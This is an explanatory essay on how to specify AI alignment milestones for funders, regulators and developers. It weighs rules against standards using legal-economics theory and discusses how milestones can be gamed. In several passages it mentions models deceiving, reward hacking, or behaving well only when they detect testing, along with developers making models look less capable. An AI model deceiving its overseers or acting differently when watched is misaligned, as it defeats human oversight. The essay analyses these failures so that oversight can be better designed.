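# Rules or standards: how to specify milestones for progress in AI alignment

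## What is an alignment milestone, and what makes it a rule or a standard?

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. The word "alignment" also covers the research that aims at this. The research is necessary because nobody writes the behaviour of a modern AI model line by line. Developers train the model, partly by rewarding some outputs over others, and then have to find out what they have made. A model may behave well under test and badly afterwards, and this matters more as people hand more work over to it. Whether people lose control of a model depends, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on how carefully its developers train it, on how well they can look inside it, and on whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. (Dario Amodei is the chief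 executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers.)

An alignment milestone is a stated level of alignment progress on which a payment, a permission or a public commitment depends. Anyone deciding whether to hold a model back needs a view on how much alignment is enough, and a milestone makes that view explicit. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which proposes a single large project to build AI of roughly human generality, argues that the project needs clear metrics because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. The project should set metrics for problems such as deception and reward hacking (a model earning its reward by a route its trainers did not intend), and reassess its chances as the models grow more capable. If it can see early that it is not on track, it may be able to stop before a catastrophe. Without metrics, the people running the project would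 have only their own beliefs to judge whether it was on track.

A funder has a more ordinary reason to use milestones: they let it pay for progress rather than effort and rely less on a research group's own account of how things are going. For example, a foundation might give a group a two-year grant but hold back half the money until the group has a method that detects deception in models it has not seen before. AI safety already has a related form of payment for results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* mention a bug bounty that rewards anyone who finds certain ways around the company's safeguards.

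A regulator can make permission to release a model depend on a milestone. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals before the US Congress, neither of which was law in early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. A government can also grant permission without a statute. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the US government's request, and that the administration then cleared a broad launch in July 2026. Such permission rests on an alignment milestone only if the developer has to show something about alignment, and a government may care just as much about what criminals could do with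 a perfectly obedient model.

Developers make promises to the public, and sometimes propose that their competitors make the same ones. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman offered a starting point for shared safety standards across the industry. One of their principles is that developers should go beyond each successive level of capability only after demonstrating "that sufficient safeguards are in place". Staff, customers and rivals can hold a company to a promise like this only if they can tell when the company has broken it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, doubted that they could, and called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That doubt is understandable, because the word "sufficient" has little content until somebody judges a particular case.

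### Content before the act, or after it

A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule. A driver can tell from the speedometer whether they are complying, and a court needs to know only how fast the car was going. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. The driver has to guess what a court would think reasonable, and the court has to consider the fog, the traffic and perhaps the condition of the tyres.

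A requirement is a rule if somebody fixes its content before anyone acts. It is a standard if whoever judges whether the requirement was met decides its content afterwards. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, recommends this definition for economic analysis because everyday usage mixes several separate questions. His example is a law on water pollution. Legislators can list the hazardous substances that nobody may release, or they can ban the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide which ones those are. For an alignment milestone, "pass test T at 99%" is a rule and "make a strong case that the model is safe" is a standard.

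Kaplow adds that the distinction is one of degree, and that wording alone does not determine it. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a certain government study of dangerous substances, the general ban works almost like a list. Similarly, a regulator might set a milestone that requires "adequate evidence of honesty" but, in case after case, look only at the score on one well-known test. Once developers noticed, the milestone would function as a rule, even though it was worded as a standard.

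Fixing a rule's content in advance can lead to two kinds of error. The 65 mph limit is what lawyers call over-inclusive, because it prohibits a careful driver from going faster on an empty road at dawn, even when that would be safe. It is also under-inclusive, because it allows someone to drive at 60 in thick fog. A standard can in principle avoid both errors if the adjudicator judges well.

Rules can be complex and standards simple, though people often assume the reverse. Kaplow's example of complex rules is the tax code. It is a set of rules because legislators and officials write most of its content in advance, and it is far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax a person ought to pay. An adjudicator applying a standard, meanwhile, may consider very little. In an ordinary negligence case over a modest sum, nobody commissions expert studies, and the court decides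 on a few obvious facts. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue in *On the Virtues of Simple Standards* that such crude standards can still work well, because people hold different beliefs about what the law requires of them, and those differences can match differences in what an ideal law would require of each person. An alignment milestone with forty tests, a separate pass mark for each and a page of exceptions would be a complex rule. "The model must not deceive its users" would be a simple standard if the adjudicator only read a sample of conversations and formed an opinion.

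How strict a milestone is also doesn't depend on whether it is a rule or a standard. A speed limit on an open motorway is a rule whether it is set at a strict 20 mph or a lenient 120. A milestone that a model meets by getting half marks on an easy test is a rule, but it is very easy to meet, whereas "persuade a panel of hostile experts that no serious doubt remains" is a standard that perhaps no current model could meet. Wanting tougher milestones is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer either form.

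The terminology can be misleading. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts specific rules with high-level principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Such principles are standards in Kaplow's sense. But the "safety standards" a government agency publishes may consist almost entirely of rules. Published norms of that kind are better called technical standards.

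### Milestones and capability thresholds

Most published commitments by AI developers depend on what a model can do, not on how well aligned it is. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra duties or safeguards once a model reaches it. Such thresholds are a standard part of frontier safety policies, the documents in which developers state which risks they track and what they will do about them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. Every policy METR studied for the survey's first edition in 2024 used capability thresholds.

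The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses two concepts that help distinguish capability thresholds from alignment milestones. In the third essay of a series on how to solve the alignment problem, he describes each developer as having a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. In these terms, a capability threshold is a point on the frontier, and an alignment milestone is a claim about how far the range extends.

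Crossing a capability threshold means tighter security, more testing and perhaps a delayed release, so a developer near one is tempted to make its model look less capable than it is. It can do this by testing lightly and not trying very hard to draw out the model's best work. Reaching an alignment milestone brings money or permission, so the developer is instead tempted to make the model look better behaved than it is. It can do this by choosing favourable tests or training on material that resembles them.

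Developers want their models to look weak only on tests that carry a penalty, because they also advertise what their models can do. A poor test can help a developer meet an alignment milestone as well as stay under a capability threshold. If the milestone is "testers found no deception", a developer can meet it by using a test too weak to find any. A milestone that requires the developer to demonstrate something positive is less vulnerable to poor tests.

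The two devices also interact. Under OpenAI's principle, a developer must demonstrate safeguards only when it reaches the next capability threshold, so a company that judged its model to be below the threshold would not have to demonstrate anything. Informed parties can disagree about such judgements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's judgement was the one its incentive would predict, though the disagreement is not evidence of misreporting.

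### What a milestone can refer to

The most ambitious candidate is a finished solution. In the first essay of his series, Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved when four conditions hold:

- People have avoided a "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
- People have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, that is, AI vastly better than human experts at nearly every cognitive task.
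- They have built superintelligent AI agents.
- They have become able to draw out those agents' main beneficial abilities safely.

Carlsmith calls it "avoiding" the problem if such agents are never built, and "handling" it if they are built but can be used safely only for limited purposes, such as mathematical research. He also sets aside several stricter definitions, including safety for even the most powerful agents anyone could ever build, safety that lets careful developers keep pace with reckless competitors, and safety that lasts forever. A funder who offered a prize for "solving alignment" would have to choose among all these definitions, and applicants could reasonably assume different ones.

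Even after that choice, a finished solution makes a poor milestone for most purposes. Carlsmith's definition is careful, but it rests on phrases such as "main benefits", which he explains as getting into the rough ballpark, so somebody would have to judge whether it had been met. Worse, nobody could make that judgment until superintelligent agents existed, which is too late for a regulator deciding whether to let a company build them. A finished solution works better as a general goal. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) reviews the company's progress under five headings, the first of which is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", though it is hard to see how a payment could depend on that sentence.

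Carlsmith sees a case for an earlier goal, which is to get safe help from AIs that fall short of superintelligence but could still greatly improve the safety of what comes next. In the later essay he calls such intermediate goals waystations. His examples include a global pause in frontier development, high-fidelity emulations of human brains, the ability to formally verify certain safety properties of an AI system, a large advance in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and automated alignment researchers, which are AIs that help significantly with aligning more advanced ones. He writes that a good waystation makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there.

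Waystations differ in how precisely anyone can define them in advance. Diplomats could define a global pause in detail, down to the amount of computing power each company may use. "Some large amount of progress" on interpretability gives no such detail. The automated researcher falls in between. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which the company's model Claude worked without human direction on ten categories of alignment failure, searching the literature, proposing methods and training other models. In all ten, Claude found fixes that improved scores on the target tests without degrading the trained models' capabilities. If someone had defined the milestone beforehand as "an AI improves scores on public alignment tests in ten categories without degrading capabilities", Claude would have met it in August 2026. But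 the waystation was an AI that helps significantly with aligning more advanced systems, and whether Claude does so is still open to argument.

A single research result is often easier to define. If the result is a theorem, a funder can write out the statement beforehand and a computer can check the proof. Somebody must still judge whether the theorem is worth having, but they do so before the work instead of after it. Experimental results are harder to define. Anthropic says in the same piece that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging, but that researchers do have tools to quantify common failures such as deception and flattery. A funder can therefore define a reduction in a known failure in advance. Defining the discovery of a failure that nobody has thought of yet is much harder, though that discovery might be worth more.

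A regulator will usually care about a property of one model, the one that a company wants to release. Some other industries set numerical targets for safety. Aircraft designers, for example, work to failure probabilities below one in a billion per flight-hour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites that figure but warns against copying it. Alignment has no long record of accidents from which to calculate rates, no agreed list of ways to fail, and no stable technology whose past resembles its future. Developers' own claims are accordingly qualitative, and someone has to judge whether they are justified. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, for example, that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, expected this reliance on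 judgment in an early planning essay. He wrote that once models came near human-level autonomy, the company would probably not be able to specify in advance which tests a system had to pass. It would instead commit to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and fix only the high-level criteria for approving one.

Milestones about a single model are also limited because a model could pass many existing tests and still serve its users badly. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) scored existing tests on eight dimensions and found that they cover too little of how systems behave in actual use. One dimension, for example, is whether a test gives credit for asking the user what an unclear request means. A test scores zero if it treats every request as fixed and complete, which real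 requests seldom are.

That is one argument for attaching milestones to a working practice, such as monitoring what models do inside the company or letting outsiders inspect them. Practices are the easiest to define in advance. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has done so. But a company can hire an auditor and learn nothing, and its models will be no better aligned. Of these candidates, the easiest to define in advance tend to be the furthest from alignment. Theorems are a partial exception, if anyone can prove one that matters.

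### Three tests for choosing the form

The choice between a rule and a standard depends on how each would work in practice, and three tests cover most of the important considerations.

Gaming means meeting the wording of a requirement without serving its purpose. It is a risk whenever a milestone relies on a proxy, which is something measurable, such as a test score, used in place of what one cares about. Bowman suggests checking for this risk by imagining that another developer adopts your safety policy word for word but is run by someone who thinks the safety concerns are nonsense. If the policy is well worded, that company will still behave safely, or at least will fail where everyone can see it.

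Judging whether a milestone has been met requires time, expertise and access to the model, and developers also have to work out beforehand whether their plans will pass. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how often people will use the milestone.

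Rules and standards differ in how they adapt to research developments that nobody foresaw. Suppose a regulator requires developers to monitor the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, and a new kind of model then reasons in a form that people cannot read. Under a rule, the developer might satisfy the wording by monitoring whatever text remained. Under a standard, an adjudicator could consider the monitoring's purpose, and would then have to decide, without precedent, what should count in its place.

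## When does a rule cost less than a standard?

A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to interpret and apply. Which one takes less work overall therefore depends heavily on how many cases there will be and how similar they are.

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) gave an early economic account of this trade-off. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) addressed the related question of how precisely American government agencies should word their regulations. Kaplow credits both works with many of the points in his *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).

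### From drafting to conduct

Kaplow's argument starts with drafting, which takes more work for a rule than for a standard. Korobkin (2000) points out in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* that to set a sensible speed limit, legislators have to think about a car doing 75 mph on a dry day, the same car in rain, a faster car on a dry day, and so on. They can skip nearly all of this if they write "drive at a reasonable speed" instead.

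The savings come at the expense of whoever has to comply. Looking up a rule is easy, but predicting how a court will apply a standard may mean studying the court's past decisions or doing original research. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer who wants to put a by-product in a landfill near some houses. If the law permits disposal "where reasonable", the manufacturer probably has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the cost of other sites before it can guess whether the plan is legal. But he adds that a standard that refers to what others in the same business do may be easier to learn than a complicated rule, because a company need only look at its competitors.

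Judging also takes more work under a standard. An adjudicator applying a rule only has to establish the facts, because the rule's author has already settled what follows from them. Under a standard, the adjudicator also has to decide what follows, and usually has to look at a wider range of facts. A standard will probably also lead to more disputes. According to Korobkin, people tend to go to court when they disagree about who would win, and a clear rule leaves them less to disagree about.

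The last step concerns what people do. People can only adapt their conduct to what they expect an adjudicator to decide, so a standard doesn't necessarily produce better conduct just because the adjudicator can fit it to each case. Kaplow argues that if a rule costs people less to learn than a standard, their conduct is more likely to reflect the rule's content. Eric Posner (1997), the son of Ehrlich's co-author Richard Posner, goes through the possible cases in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*. If nobody finds out what the law requires, legislators need only compare the cost of drafting the rule with the total cost of judging under the standard. If everyone takes legal advice under either form, the cost of that advice counts as well. If people learn rules but not standards, the rule has a further advantage because it leads them to take better precautions.

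Kaplow argues that a rule costs less than a standard when cases are frequent and similar. The drafter does the work of specifying the rule once, and every later case then takes less work to decide. If cases are rare, the drafter may do a lot of research on situations that never arise. If cases differ widely, a single rule will fit few of them, and the drafter would need to write many rules.

### A worked example

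A simple formula captures most of this:

Total cost = P + nL + nA + H

P is the cost of drafting the requirement, and n is the number of times people use it. For each use, L is the cost of learning what the requirement is, and A is the cost of judging whether someone has met it. H is the total harm from misdirected conduct, including harm from people who comply with a bad requirement and from people who misunderstand a good one.

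The formula is a simplification. It uses the same n for learning and judging, though a hundred companies might study a requirement that an adjudicator applies to only five of them. It treats L and A as constant, though later cases may be easier than the first. It also adds up costs that fall on different people, and who bears them matters a good deal to a regulator with a small budget.

Suppose a regulator wants developers to show that a model is honest before they release it. It could spend $5 million developing a test and a pass mark, after which each developer would spend $0.02 million finding out what it had to do and the regulator would spend $0.05 million checking the result. Or it could spend $0.2 million writing a general requirement of honesty. Each developer would then spend $0.5 million working out what evidence might persuade the regulator, and each judgement would cost $1 million.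 These figures are invented. Suppose also, for now, that H is the same under both forms. Leaving H out, the totals in millions of dollars are:

| Uses | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.07 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 5.21 | 4.70 |
| 4 | 5.28 | 6.20 |
| 6 | 5.42 | 9.20 |

The rule costs $4.8 million more to draft than the standard and saves $1.43 million each time someone uses it. It breaks even after about 3.4 uses (4.8 / 1.43), so it costs less in total from the fourth use onwards.

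How long a rule lasts matters as much as how often people use it. At three uses a year, a rule that is obsolete after one year costs $5.21 million, more than the standard's $4.7 million. If the rule lasts two years, it costs $5.42 million, well below the standard's $9.2 million. A regulator who had to write a completely new rule for the second year would spend $10.42 million over the two years, more than the standard would have cost.

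The break-even point also moves if adjudicators explain their decisions. Korobkin describes a law that landlords must provide "habitable" apartments. Once a court has held that an apartment without heating is uninhabitable, and later courts follow that decision, the standard contains a small rule about heating. Suppose the regulator published its reasons in the first two honesty cases, and this halved the cost of learning and judging in every later one. The rule would then cost less from the fifth use instead of the fourth. The shift is small because the first two cases would still cost the full amount.

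The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that H is equal, which means that the $5 million rule is as good as the regulator's case-by-case judgement. A regulator could write a much cheaper rule, perhaps for $0.1 million, by picking an existing test and a round number. Its administrative cost would be lower than the standard's from the first use, but it might do nothing for honesty. The claim that rules cost more to write therefore applies to rules of a given quality.

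Differences in harm can easily outweigh all other differences in cost. Suppose that wrongly approving a dishonest model causes $1 billion of harm on average. The rule saves $1.43 million per use, so one additional wrong approval in every 700 uses would cancel the saving. If the rule did worse than that, it would not be worthwhile however often it was used. Likewise, a standard whose adjudicator made slightly more mistakes than the rule would be a much worse choice than the rule.

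### How much detail, and for how long?

A regulator who has chosen a rule still has to decide how detailed to make it. Diver illustrates this choice by comparing three ways to specify when airline pilots must retire. The first bars anyone from flying a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday, which was the American rule when he wrote. The second bars anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third is a set of tables listing every combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other variables that disqualifies a pilot.

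He compares them on three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a clear, shared meaning, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. The birthday rule is perfectly transparent but grounds many pilots who could safely keep flying. The risk version is close to the underlying aim, but people will interpret it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use. Fixing one flaw in a version usually creates another. If the regulator exempts older pilots who are "reasonably healthy", the rule becomes vague. If it exempts those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, the rule is clear but has little to do with flying.

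Diver also suggests measuring these qualities with an experiment, though he considers it an expensive proxy. Researchers would give hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who have to use the rule. Agreement among the respondents would indicate transparency, agreement with the rule's author congruence, and the time they took accessibility. This seems well worth doing for alignment milestones. A funder could invent a dozen research results and ask applicants and reviewers which of them would earn the payment. If the respondents disagreed about half of the results, the funder would learn something about L and A before spending much.

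Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, adds that some people will choose not to learn complex rules. In his encyclopedia survey, Kaplow gives the example of detailed regulations on which roads may carry hazardous substances. Most drivers ignore them, but hauliers who carry such loads every week learn them, and those are the people whose conduct matters. So widespread ignorance does not show that a rule is too complicated. Neither does heavy spending on compliance, which may only reflect how many people have a good reason to learn the rule. A leading AI developer is in the hauliers' position, because it has the resources to read forty pages of testing requirements if permission to sell its main product depends on them, while a three-person research group applying for a grant probably doesn't.

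Kaplow also finds that precision is worth more when some people's actions are much more harmful than others', and worth less when adjudicators find it expensive to tell the cases apart. Both conditions plausibly hold for AI models. An error in a model that drafts emails is a nuisance, while the same error in a model that runs experiments unattended could be serious. An outsider may need months of access to find out whether a model's errors are minor or serious.

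Detailed rules go out of date sooner when their subject changes quickly. *On the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* (Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi, 2007) treats specificity as an investment, in which lawmakers put in effort at the start and the benefit builds up as courts apply the law. The faster a law becomes obsolete, the less specific it should be. Korobkin makes a similar point with a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year and cheap enough the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from installing it would need amending, but a requirement to take all cost-justified precautions would be right in both years. An alignment milestone that names a particular test is like the rule about the device, because the next generation of models may make the test trivial.

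### When developers know more than the regulator

Kaplow (1992) assumes that compliance costs are public information. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, drop that assumption, which changes the choice between rules and standards in ways that seem important for AI.

One example is a bureau that regulates how much capital banks hold as a cushion against losses. Each bank can hold a high or low level. A high level makes the financial system safer, but the bank bears the cost and gets none of the benefit. This cost is smaller than the public benefit for some banks and larger for others. Only the bank knows which is true in its case, and the bureau must impose the same requirement on all of them.

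Under a rule, the bureau sets the required level using its initial estimate of how many banks have low costs. Under a standard, it tells banks to take due care, infers their costs from what they do, and only then sets the requirement. The bureau therefore gets information that it could not get under a rule. But banks that held too little must pay extra to catch up, and banks that held too much have wasted money. The information is worth most when the bureau is very uncertain about costs and when late adjustment is cheap.

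The size of the banks matters too. If there are many small banks, each has little influence on what the bureau concludes, so their choices are informative. A single large bank knows that the bureau is watching, and may hold too little capital today to get an easier requirement tomorrow. Kotowski and colleagues find that the bureau can often still learn something useful from a large bank's choices. But if late adjustment is expensive, the bureau may do better to announce a rule and commit to it.

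The same thing could happen with an AI developer. Suppose a training method makes a model easier to oversee, which is worth $10 million to the public. Using the method from the start costs the developer $6 million, while retraining the model later costs $11 million. A regulator with a rule can require the method in advance, for a net public gain of $4 million. A regulator with a standard sees the model only after training, when the method would cost more than it is worth. A sensible regulator would then not require retraining, and a developer that foresaw this would not use the method.

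Frontier AI looks much more like the case with a few large banks. Very few companies build the most capable models, and retraining is slow and expensive, which gives a regulator a reason to prefer rules regardless of the number of cases. A foundation that funds a hundred small research groups is in the opposite position. No single group can do much to shape the foundation's view of what is feasible, so the foundation can learn from the groups' proposals and early results before it decides how much to demand.

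A rule requires the regulator to enforce it even when enforcement looks wasteful. Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator will do so, perhaps because it would suffer for breaking its word. This assumption may be optimistic when the rule applies to a handful of companies that governments regard as strategically important.

### What follows for alignment milestones

Alignment milestones tend to be few, varied and short-lived. These features favour standards over rules, but they apply to some milestones more than others. Mistakes about milestones can also have serious consequences.

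A prize for a new research result is used once, or perhaps twice. In the worked example, a rule used once would cost less than a standard only if it cost less than $1.63 million to write, so a funder should normally choose a standard. The exception is a theorem, where P and A are both small enough that a rule makes sense even for a single use.

A national regulator might use a rule far more often than "few" suggests. If each of the twelve companies with a frontier safety policy sought approval for two models a year, the regulator would use the rule in the example 24 times a year, and it would pay for itself in about seven weeks. But an adequate rule may cost much more than $5 million, because drafting it could involve solving a research problem first. A $50 million rule would break even after 35 uses, or nearly a year and a half at the same pace, and a new training method might well make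 it obsolete by then. For some properties, such as the absence of hidden goals, perhaps nobody could write an adequate rule, whatever the budget.

The theory also suggests splitting a milestone into parts. Some questions come up in the same form for every model, such as whether the developer kept its monitoring records or gave an outside auditor the access it had promised. Rules suit these questions because they come up often and mistakes about them do little harm. Whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe enough is a different question each time, so it suits a standard. As adjudicators meet the same argument repeatedly, they could turn their answer to it into a rule.

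High stakes justify spending more on whichever parts of the process reduce error. That might mean a longer drafting period or a better-staffed adjudicator, so high stakes do not in themselves favour a rule or a standard. Saving $1.43 million per model is a poor reason to choose a rule if a mistake could cost a thousand times as much.

Kaplow's main analysis concerns courts that judge conduct after it has happened, but permission to release a model is a kind of licence, which he treats differently. Refusing a licence prevents harm directly, whether or not the applicant understood the requirement, so accurate judging is worth more and the applicant's ignorance matters less. This weakens one of the main arguments for rules but does not remove it, because a developer that misunderstands the requirement may spend a large sum training a model that it cannot release. Kaplow also observes that contracts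 and the internal organisation of firms raise the same questions about detail, so much of this reasoning applies to grants and developers' own commitments.

### Can the adjudicator find the right answer?

The case for standards assumes that an adjudicator who looks at the facts afterwards can discover what the requirement should have been. This is reasonable for many laws. If a company has released a chemical into a river, a court can call toxicologists to study the chemical and its effects, though this may be expensive. Even the model of bank regulation, in which the bureau knows little about costs, assumes that the bureau knows the benefit of holding more capital.

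This assumption often fails for alignment. A model may behave well on a test because it is aligned or because it can tell it is being tested, and the two can produce the same results. A year without problems after release is some evidence of alignment, but the model may not yet have had an opportunity to do serious harm. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no one able to adjudicate.

In the formula, spending more on A no longer reliably reduces H. The regulator in the example pays about $1 million extra for each judgement because individual attention is supposed to produce a better answer. But if the adjudicator cannot tell an honest model from one that is good at seeming honest, the decisive fact is hidden, and the flexibility to consider every relevant fact adds little accuracy.

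This does not show that rules are better, because the person who drafts a rule cannot see the decisive fact either, and has to decide earlier. An adjudicator might learn two things by waiting. One is how this model turned out, which may remain unclear for a long time. The other is what the field has discovered in the meantime, such as a new way of looking inside models or a demonstration that a popular test is worthless. The field's knowledge does accumulate, so waiting has some value even if nobody ever learns the truth about the first model. The argument for a standard in alignment rests mainly on this general progress, so it is stronger for a milestone due in three years than for one due next month.

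The assumption also holds better for some milestones than for others. A funder that wants a method for detecting deception can have one team train a model to deceive in a particular way, then test whether another team's method detects it. The funder knows the right answer in this test, but still has to judge whether planted deception resembles deception that arises by accident. That is a narrower problem than deciding whether an unfamiliar model is honest.

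The economic analysis also assumes that people respond rationally to both rules and standards. Korobkin relaxes this assumption and argues that biases in judgement may affect the two differently. One is self-serving bias, the tendency to read unclear evidence in one's own favour. Developers who sincerely want to comply could still persuade themselves that "adequate evidence" means roughly the evidence they already have, and a numerical pass mark leaves less room for this. Another is hindsight bias, which makes an outcome look more predictable than it was. An adjudicator who knows that a model later caused harm may decide that the original evidence was obviously weak, and one who knows that it caused none may be too generous. Korobkin also suggests that the form of a law affects how well it signals a community's norms, but it is hard to say which form this favours in AI alignment, where norms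 are still unsettled.

Posner's more basic objection is that a legislature that knew enough to choose between the forms would also know enough to write the rule. To choose, it needs to estimate the cost of drafting, the cost of judging, the price of legal advice, and the probability and size of the harm with and without good information. If it doesn't know these things, it has to decide whether finding out is worth the expense, then whether that decision deserves a study of its own, and so on without end. Posner considers this problem especially awkward for a theory about saving effort in making law, though he does not think it is fatal to economics in general and accepts that a model can usefully draw attention to what matters.

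Rough guesses of the administrative costs are often good enough. In the example, a regulator that expected a hundred uses would prefer the rule unless drafting it cost more than about $143 million, so it hardly matters whether drafting costs $5 million or $15 million. Posner's objection applies much more strongly to H, because estimating how often a test would approve a dangerous model requires knowing a good deal about which models are dangerous, and anyone who knew that would already have most of what they needed to write a good milestone.

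Posner also doubts that lawmakers reason like this. In his account, courts tend to derive a rule when earlier cases agree and fall back on a standard when those cases are sparse or inconsistent, while legislatures mostly copy earlier laws. Similarly, AI developers' shared reliance on capability thresholds could come from reading one another's documents as easily as from a common calculation about costs.

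## How can milestones be gamed, and does a standard resist it better?

Nobody can measure alignment directly, so milestones rely on proxies, such as a score on a deception test or the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Each proxy differs from alignment in some cases. For example, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on refusals but be useless.

The gap does little damage when nothing depends on the score. Researchers who run a deception test only to learn about their model have no reason to train it to score well, but they do if half of their grant depends on the result. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

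Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, is too strong if taken literally. A prize for a computer-checked proof turns a measure into a target, but the measure is as good as before. Targeting a measure makes it worse when people can raise it more easily than they can improve what it stands for, as they can with most tests of alignment.

### Effort moves to the work that pays

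A proxy can fail even when nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Earlier economic models could not represent this dispute because the worker in them had only one task.

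In the new model, a worker divides their attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The worker receives a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with each measured result. The burden on the worker depends only on the total attention they give, so a larger bonus for one task draws attention away from the rest. The harder it is to measure one task, therefore, the weaker the bonus should be on any task that competes with it for attention. Sometimes the best contract pays only the fixed sum, even when the employer can measure some of the work well.

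Suppose a foundation funds ten alignment researchers, who can either lower a model's rate of deception on a published test or look for kinds of failure that nobody has a test for. The foundation can measure only the first kind of work. Suppose also that each kind is worth ten times the square root of the number of people doing it, so the first few people contribute the most. On a flat grant, the researchers split evenly between the two, and their work is worth about 44.7 in total, or about 22.4 for each kind.

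The foundation then adds a bonus for the test score. All ten move to the measured work, and the bonus makes them work as hard as twelve. Their work is now worth 34.6. The part the foundation can see has risen by 55%, but the total has fallen by 23%. The ten would have to do the work of twenty for the bonus to match the flat grant.

These numbers are invented, and in practice some researchers would continue the unmeasured work because they cared about it. A flat grant also depends on people doing a decent amount of work without a bonus. That seems a reasonable assumption about most alignment researchers, but perhaps not about a company that has to be forced to do any safety work.

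Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer can keep some of the bonus by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, then paying only the first by results. A foundation could pay one group for reducing known failures and give another a flat grant to look for new ones. A regulator can't divide the tasks this way, because the developer that trained a model is responsible for all of its behaviour, measured or not.

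A standard partly helps with this problem. An adjudicator who looks at a group's work as a whole can credit an unexpected discovery that no test would have picked up. But the group will still put its effort into whatever the adjudicator notices, which may be a clear report or an impressive demonstration.

### Safety scores that rise without safety work

A developer may also reach a milestone without doing any alignment work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far scores on safety tests follow a model's general ability. They tested 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found the single dimension that accounted for the most variation in their scores, about 71%. They used each model's position on this dimension as its capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability agreed with their ranking on each of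 about two dozen safety measures.

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. In this selection, a higher score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
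| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 82%. In 2024, TruthfulQA scores therefore tracked general ability about as closely as scores on one exam track scores on the other. The next larger model could probably have met a milestone that required a higher TruthfulQA score, even if its developer had done nothing to make it more honest.

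How much this matters depends on who set the milestone. A funder would have paid for something that was going to happen anyway. A regulator that wants models to avoid falsehoods might not care why they do, though it should care that the same growth in ability made the models more useful to someone building a weapon.

Bad tests are also hard to spot just by thinking about them. Ren and colleagues looked at two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while the root mean square calibration error correlated at only 20.1%. Someone drafting a milestone could easily pick the Brier score and believe they had chosen a measure of calibration. A low correlation with accuracy doesn't make a test good either, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

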